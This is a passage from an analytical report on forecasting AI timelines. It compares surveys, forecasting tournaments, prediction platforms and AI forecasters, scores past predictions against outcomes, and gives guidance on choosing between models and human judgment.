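| Revenue | From present revenue to a guessed multiple of it | Revenue and ECI scores stop rising together, for example after a price war |

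## Collecting judgmental forecasts

Three people chose the inputs to the AI Futures Model, and Cotra alone set the weights on her anchors. Collecting forecasts from dozens or thousands of people makes the result less dependent on any one person's mistakes, but the result still depends heavily on who is asked and on the exact wording of the question.

### Five projects

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. The sample is very large, but respondents worked alone and were not paid for accuracy.

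On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so the estimate reflects new information. This median has ranked among the ten best forecasters on the site over every two-year period since 2016, though the ranking covers only questions that have resolved. In early December 2026, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was April 2030.

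Samotsvety pools the views of a few people with strong forecasting records. In January 2023 the team gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Epoch AI's review lists the 2030 figure as 28%. A small team can discuss a question in depth, but people who work together closely may also share blind spots.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. Participants forecast first alone and then in teams, which wrote up their arguments. Because some forecasts extended to 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thinking, but it can also encourage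 people to hide opinions they expect others to reject. The median forecast for the arrival of "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three narrower tests.

The institute has run its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public to see whether the same people change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, which is long for a survey but very short compared with a four-month tournament.

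In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 LEAP results, the median AGI date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Under that condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, so their unconditional chance by then is about 20%.

| Project | Forecasters | Collected | Result |
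|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2047 (every task) |
| Metaculus | Anyone | December 2026 | 50% by April 2030 |
| Samotsvety | Small selected team | January 2023 | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |
| XPT | Superforecasters / experts | October 2022 | 50% by 2060 / 2046 |
| LEAP | Superforecasters / experts | April–May 2026 | About 40% by 2047 / 2050 |

Only Metaculus and LEAP have figures from 2026, and even LEAP's are seven months old, which is a long time in this field. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

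### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts asked another group of researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey, the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The gap in the 2016 survey was 77 years.

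The occupation version first asked respondents to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more distant. Whatever the reason, quoting only the 2047 figure leaves out much of what researchers said.

The format of the answer also affects forecasts, especially of small probabilities. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with a "1 in X" chance and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Estimates of a median arrival year are probably less sensitive to the format, but estimates of the chance of AGI within the next year might be just as sensitive.

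Sometimes a survey's report leaves the definition in doubt. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 post compares AGI with a 90th-percentile professional and limits its cost. A footnote compares it with the top human performance on most non-physical work and sets no cost limit. AGI could arrive years apart under the two definitions, so anyone relying on the 2050 median should check which question the panellists answered.

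### Forecasts that contradict each other

After the XPT, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined in the question as world output growing more than 15% in a year. They gave a 3% chance that output would grow that fast by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The forecasts from experts as a whole were further apart, at 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. AI specialists gave 15% and 5%.

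If everyone in a group gives 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the group's median for 2100 must also be at least as high, so the use of medians doesn't explain the problem. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered each question, and if they were the same 78 people, some of them must have contradicted themselves. I suspect the label is responsible, because "transformative AI" brings to mind a story about how fast growth could happen, while a question that mentions only growth brings to mind the historical record.

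The superforecasters' answers about AGI are also hard to reconcile. In the tournament, they gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI, would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance by 2100. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by 2070. In the follow-up, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. The follow-up defined AGI more strictly, as AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that changes the world as much as such a replacement would, and it offered no reward for accuracy. Even so, these forecasts are not good enough evidence for a plan that depends on whether the chance is 13% or 42%.

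### Predicting what other people will say

In its first wave, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

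Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose a panellist sees a 40% chance of very rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 5, or 39%, but the most likely share is 5%. The panellist could reasonably give either answer, and a reader who sees only that answer can't work out that the panellist's probability was 40%.

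One of the report's co-authors at first defended the wording, because asking about the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that official statistics won't resolve. After the blogger titotal took up the criticism, the institute corrected the report in December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

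The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and no option described less progress. The author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. If panellists disagree that much about what AI can already do, two who give the same answer may expect quite different things.

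LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the first problem because its answers are actual probabilities. It also relies on the panel's verdict, but it asks how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree.

### Who answers

On the day the XPT closed, Metaculus users' median forecast for a version of AGI was about 2040. The XPT superforecasters' median for "advanced AI", an easier target, was 2060. The harder target should have had the later date, so the twenty-year gap must come from the forecasters and how they worked. Some XPT teams argued that Metaculus attracts people who are too optimistic about AI progress.

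Researchers' forecasts can vary with their background. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, so newcomers do not explain the early dates. A different mix of countries could have moved the survey's overall result by decades.

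LEAP has found little difference between the forecasts of different professions. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The general public, by contrast, expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. For a small panel, the mix of professions therefore probably matters less than how the organiser recruits the experts.

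Organisers should also check how many people answered each question. Only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI in the XPT, and only five answered the question about Bostrom, so recruiting one or two different people could have changed either median a lot.

Collecting forecasts from superforecasters requires the same care. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on world affairs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

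### Asking "what if?"

When two groups disagree, a conditional question can show what evidence would reduce the disagreement. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight people experienced in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, which would require effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018.

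The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The organisers then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Success on METR's existing day-long research tasks would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027. An organisation trying to settle the disagreement should therefore build the month-long test.

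The same method also identified a disagreement that evidence of faster progress would not resolve. The groups forecast four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use in a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. When participants supposed that progress had tripled in speed, both groups raised their forecasts, but the gap remained. Their written reasons suggest why. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on that and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly.

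The exact figures mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Conditional answers are also easy to misread as claims about causes. Alexander points out that people may expect a bad economy if one party wins an election because they think a bad economy would help that party win. Similarly, if AI can do month-long research by 2027, progress was probably already fast for other reasons.

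### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast many questions cheaply. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

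Agreement like that doesn't show that any of them is right, so researchers compare people and programs on questions whose answers later become known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

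Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raised three objections in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions the superforecasters never saw. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and made few updates, which is not how they normally forecast. Finally, an AI system may just copy the market price it is given, as suggested by the correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its instructions.

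The company has an interest in the result, but independent work supports the last point. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse than the market price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. On these questions, a forecaster may be able to match the best humans by doing little more than repeating the market price.

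Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions, and the systems can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(the AI team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ the professionals'). In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best AI systems averaged −20, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26 for the latest round. That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though professionals still took the top four individual places.

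A team of all 274 systems scored −12, much worse than the team of ten selected for their results on other questions. Asking one model fifty times is even less like consulting fifty people, because the answers come from the same training and probably many of the same sources.

None of these contests includes forecasts decades ahead. Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that AI progress has been an unusually hard subject for both human and AI forecasters. Today, a panel could sensibly include a language model as one more member and ask it to list any published timelines it consulted.

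### Running a small panel

Someone with ten willing colleagues and an afternoon can avoid most of these problems. Some of the following steps have much better evidence behind them than others.

1. **Collect first estimates privately.** Each person gives the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, before seeing anyone else's numbers. In Simula's experiment with software companies, even a budget with no basis in the cost pulled estimates down. A respected colleague's AGI date could easily have a similar effect.

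2. **Ask for written reasons.** They show whether people answered the same question, as they did in the METR pilot. They also prevent misleading summaries. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, and the institute's short summary called them "bullish". But many had written that such a win would mean little, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The XPT did not test whether writing reasons makes forecasts more accurate.

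3. **Show everyone the same trend, including its recent pace.** When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what the old seven-month doubling time implies. METR's newer estimate of 4.3 months implies 5.8 hours. A system reached 3.1 hours before the survey had even closed. Panellists can still reject the faster trend, but they should have to explain why. This step comes after the private estimates so that the organiser can see how far the trend moved them.

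4. **Check that the answers fit together.** The probability for a later year can't be lower than for an earlier one, and renaming an event shouldn't change its probability. Conditional answers need checking too. Someone who gives a tripling of AI progress an 8% chance overall, and 18% if AI passes the month-long test, can't give AI more than a 44% chance of passing, because 0.44 × 0.18 is already 0.08. The organiser should run these checks on each person's answers, since medians can hide individual contradictions. The XPT results show that even experienced forecasters need them.

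5. **Discuss the differences, then revise privately.** Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently forecast better than individuals. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement, however. Over the course of the XPT, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. The organiser should keep both rounds of estimates and report the remaining spread along with the median.

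## How judgment and simple extrapolation have fared on AI questions

A well-run panel can still be wrong, and the only direct test is to compare its forecasts with what happens. Since 2022, enough AI questions have resolved to do this, and in some cases to compare the forecasts with two crude rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the recent trend. All of the outcomes came within about three years of the forecast.

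### Forecasters against two crude rules

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either simple rule. They still did far better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy matched that of a participant at about the 3rd percentile.

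The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that assigns a rare event zero probability gets a perfect score whenever the event does not happen, while a sensible forecaster who says 3% does slightly worse. The rule would get the worst possible score if the event did happen, but three years is too short to reveal that weakness.

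Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so the result is a poor guide to AI forecasting. "No change" would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose much faster than participants expected. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
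| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models was behind all four of these results, so it is fairer to treat them as something closer to one surprise than as independent events. Superforecasters gave that surprise a probability of about one in ten and experts about one in four, which favours the experts by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, a factor of about 65.

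Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

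### A year of benchmarks, and a revenue figure

The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, ran a survey around the start of 2025 that stayed much closer to the subject. It asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had worked on or studied AI, though few for more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI later analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

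| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
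| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Where the table has two starting figures, the later one is from o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, soon after the survey opened. Even measured from the later figures, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue. "No change" was closer only on public concern, which hardly moved. The "no change" rule did well in the XPT, but it is very easy to beat in a field that changes this quickly.

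Some of the close matches were partly luck. On FrontierMath, the median forecast from people who answered before o3's results was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The nearly perfect 40% forecast came from combining the two groups. The RE-Bench outcome is based on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, higher than anyone thinks the tasks allow.

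Respondents' forecasts clearly failed on one benchmark, Cybench. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their answers. Many had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating existing scores. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On the other benchmarks, respondents were more inclined to start from recent gains and ask whether they would continue. Several on SWE-bench also noted that scores tend to rise quickly in the middle part of the curve.

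*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check whether extrapolating would have fixed the Cybench forecast. It was published in February 2025 and made forecasts for January 2026, using no judgment after the method was set. The method fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers users prefer, and then an S-shaped curve from that rating to each benchmark.

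For Cybench, the formula gave 66%, the survey's median was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. Using the formula would therefore have removed only four of the survey's twenty points of error. Most of the error came from progress that was faster than the trend. For SWE-bench Verified, the formula gave 87% and the survey 88%, and both were too high. The formula did much worse on RE-Bench, with 0.73, but the only data available to it there came from AI systems that nobody had tuned for the tasks. On the two benchmarks where the comparison is reasonable, the formula and the people surveyed were about equally accurate.

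Pimpale and colleagues also tested six versions of their method on 38 older models, repeatedly fitting each version to earlier models and predicting later ones. The typical error for the best models of the time ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the version. The two most accurate versions used the release date to predict a general measure of ability, then used that measure to predict benchmark scores. With the Elo rating as the measure, the error was 9.5 points starting from the release date and 19.7 starting from training computation. These errors are noisy because few models were at the frontier at any one time. Still, knowing how much computation developers will use may add little to a forecast of next year's benchmark scores. The release date also reflects better algorithms, which a raw count of FLOP leaves out.

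The errors on revenue are harder to explain by a failure to extrapolate, because many respondents continued a trend of twofold or threefold growth a year and were still far too low. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was about 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half arose because the median respondent underestimated growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

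Cotra came third of the 421 and still predicted only about $17 billion in revenue. She overestimated nearly every benchmark score, and on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she described herself as somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue. People who follow AI often assume the opposite, that forecasters overrate AI's usefulness.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Respondents doubted that a model could give non-experts much help with such weapons. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three areas. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

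About a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges contained it. This looks much better than the record of software developers, whose ranges are usually too narrow. However, the share was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and only 58% on revenue. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the several hundred ranges amount to only seven tests. The respondents who gave ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

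### Forecasts for 2026, scored early

In January 2026, Cotra named ten things that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She thought five of them about 80% likely and the other five about 20% likely. In August she scored them on Planned Obsolescence, with a good deal of help from two AI models:

| Task | Her probability | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
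| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Close |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Done "in spirit" |
| Match a top player at a new strategy game | 20% | Not done |
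| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not done |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not done |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text game, or a very good visual novel | 20% | Not done |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. When she scored them, 60% of the time had passed, so at an even pace AI would have completed about three. It had completed four if the two uncertain successes are counted, which is a third more than expected and fits her estimate. Without them, it had completed only two and was behind schedule. The mathematics paper is one of the uncertain cases because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions but still explained its results badly.

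Cotra's estimate therefore depends on how generously she graded two tasks. The pattern across subjects is more informative. AI was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and about on schedule in video and logistics. She pointed out that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

On a broader measure, though, AI has progressed slightly more slowly than Cotra forecast. In January the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, and her median forecast for December was 169. The August update by Lifland and colleagues put the highest score at 161. That was a gain of 7 of the 15 points with about 60% of the time gone, compared with 9 at an even pace. At the usual rate of improvement, the 2-point shortfall is a delay of less than two months.

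Cotra's forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was overtaken faster than any of her others. When she made it, the best system had a horizon of about five hours. She said the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By November, the newest published estimate was about 40 hours.

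Extrapolating the recent trend would have beaten Cotra's forecast, but extrapolating the older trend would not. On the older trend, a doubling every seven months, five hours becomes about 16 in a year. On the recent one, a doubling every 4.3 months by METR's estimate for the period since 2023, it becomes about 35. The outcome was 40 hours, so the older trend was too low by a factor of 2.4, Cotra by 1.7 and the recent trend by less than 1.2. Even in early 2026, though, either trend was a reasonable choice, because some observers expected growth to slow again.

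These factors are only approximate because the outcome is so uncertain. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra's median was already above that limit, and METR had to add longer tasks before anyone could score it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is larger than Cotra's error. Questions about the growth rate are therefore easier to score cleanly than questions about the horizon.

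LEAP's panellists made similar forecasts in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would have an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours already has an 80% horizon of about seven hours. That figure is inferred, not measured, but it suggests that all three medians were too late and that the superforecasters' was the closest. In the XPT, superforecasters had been further off than experts.

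### Grading *AI 2027*

Most forecasters give a few numbers, but *AI 2027* tells a detailed story with enough dated figures to check its accuracy. The AI Futures Project has since graded it twice.

The graders express each result as a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value by October, so the growth took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third.

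*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the first grading, put overall progress at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. One author later wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead.

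The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher mainly because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with computing power than about how much of it companies will have.

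Whether time horizons grew as fast as forecast depends on which curve they are compared with. They grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. They had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the very inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the figure need not mean that AI had caught up with the scenario. In the new grading, the prediction about public attention was the furthest off. The survey they used showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure. They also found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had placed in mid-2026.

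The authors use the pace to adjust their forecasts. If a scenario places an event 20 months after publication, the event would take about 27 months (20 ÷ 0.75) at 75% of the scenario's pace and about 33 months at 60%. On this reasoning, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at the higher pace and in early 2028 at the lower.

The method has the advantages of being simple and using the forecaster's own record. But it assumes that one pace applies throughout, and the graded part of *AI 2027* comes before AI greatly speeds up its own development. Events could follow the early chapters at 80% of the predicted speed and then never reach the later ones, or go through them faster. A good grade so far is evidence about the trends *AI 2027* extrapolated, but much weaker evidence about the feedback it added to them.

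### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve another, or to substantially help solve one. The median probabilities from the 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

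On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The solution came less than a year after the survey closed and roughly eleven years before the experts' implied median date.

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed his statement. His timing was nearly right, although a rival company published the solution. Many experts with low forecasts also argued, wrongly, that AI would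 need a new design before it could do such creative work.

Many of the low forecasters gave a different reason for their numbers. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, which they said made the early dates almost impossible. Someone could therefore have expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 and still have answered 5% for 2027. The experts' 10% combines a forecast about mathematics with a guess about how the organisers would settle the question, so pessimism about AI does not explain the whole miss.

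One surprise does not refute a forecast of 10%. The case against the panel is stronger because its forecasts of time horizons and programming scores missed in the same direction, though the three misses are hardly independent.

### From short-range scores to long-range dates

The direction of the errors depended on who was forecasting. Broad panels, such as those of the XPT and LEAP, mostly expected too little of AI. *AI 2027* predicted extraordinary progress, but progress has been slower on most measures. The AI Digest's respondents fell between these two and did well on benchmarks. This could be a reason to forecast somewhere between the panels and *AI 2027*, at least for the next year or two.

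It is much less clear that the most accurate short-range forecasters deserve more trust about the long run. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Those estimates concerned risk rather than when advanced AI would arrive, but the AI Digest survey gave a similar result for timing. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

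Two people can agree that benchmark scores will rise quickly but disagree about whether high scores bring AI close to replacing human workers. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, while Lifland's median forecast is much earlier. They differ mainly over what benchmarks measure, so scoring their benchmark forecasts can't show who is right about timelines.

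No forecast of transformative AI has yet been settled. Each year without it counts against forecasters who gave that year a high probability, but nobody can show that a median of 2050 is too late until the AI arrives. Early dates will therefore be seen to fail first, even if the late dates are further from the truth.

Forecasts can be judged partly by their revisions when outcomes are not yet known. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because any expected change should already be in the forecast. Broad forecasts have mostly moved earlier. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task moved thirteen years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Metaculus users' median for AGI went from about 2040 in October 2022 to 2030 in December 2026. By contrast, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and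 earlier during 2026. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a group reacts too slowly, although a single large surprise, such as the success of language models, could also produce it.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the experts will have given it 91% and the superforecasters 99%, a difference too small to be much evidence of who understood AI better.

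## Choosing between model and judgment for a given question

Both people and models have forecast some AI questions much better than others. The AI Digest's respondents forecast most benchmark scores well and revenue badly, so it makes little sense to trust either people or models on every question. The research on software estimates suggests five things to check before choosing between them.

1. Did the modeller fit the model to data from the setting it will predict? Closely fitted effort models did best against experts. In an AI model, each input needs its own check, because modellers often have good data on growth rates and none on the level at which the event happens.
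2. Will the relation hold over the whole extrapolation? Jørgensen cited an analysis of 12 sets of software projects in which the relation between size and effort varied greatly from one set to the next. It can also drift within a company as people learn and tools change. A rough check is to compare the number of doublings still needed with the number already in the data.
3. Does the forecaster know something important that the model lacks? Jørgensen warned that a great many variables could matter to a project and that most of them turn out not to.
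4. Has the forecaster had feedback on similar questions? In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau linked good expert judgment to tasks that people can break into parts, and poor judgment to unique tasks and those that depend on human behaviour. Forecasting transformative AI has all three features.
5. How far ahead is the event? Errors in a growth rate compound. Someone who assumes fivefold yearly growth when the true rate is fourfold will be 1.6 times too high after two years and nine times too high after ten.

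Good answers to the questions about fitting and stability favour the model, while extra information and feedback favour the person. Distance counts against both.

### Five kinds of question

| Question | Fitted to this setting? | Stable over the range? | What a person may know | Feedback | Start from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and spending, two years out | Yes | Mostly | Orders, construction, shortages | Yearly | Model |
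| Benchmark score, one year out | Yes, if the benchmark has a history | Until scores near the maximum | Little, outside AI companies | Within a year | Model |
| Company revenue, one year out | Partly | Doubtful | Prices, contracts, capacity | Within a year | Model for outsiders, judgment for people who know the business |
| Full automation of coding | Growth rates only | Unknown | A lot, inside AI companies | Only on related measures | Judgment, worked through a model |
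| World output growing over 15% a year | No | Unknown | Only general knowledge | None | A wide judgmental range |

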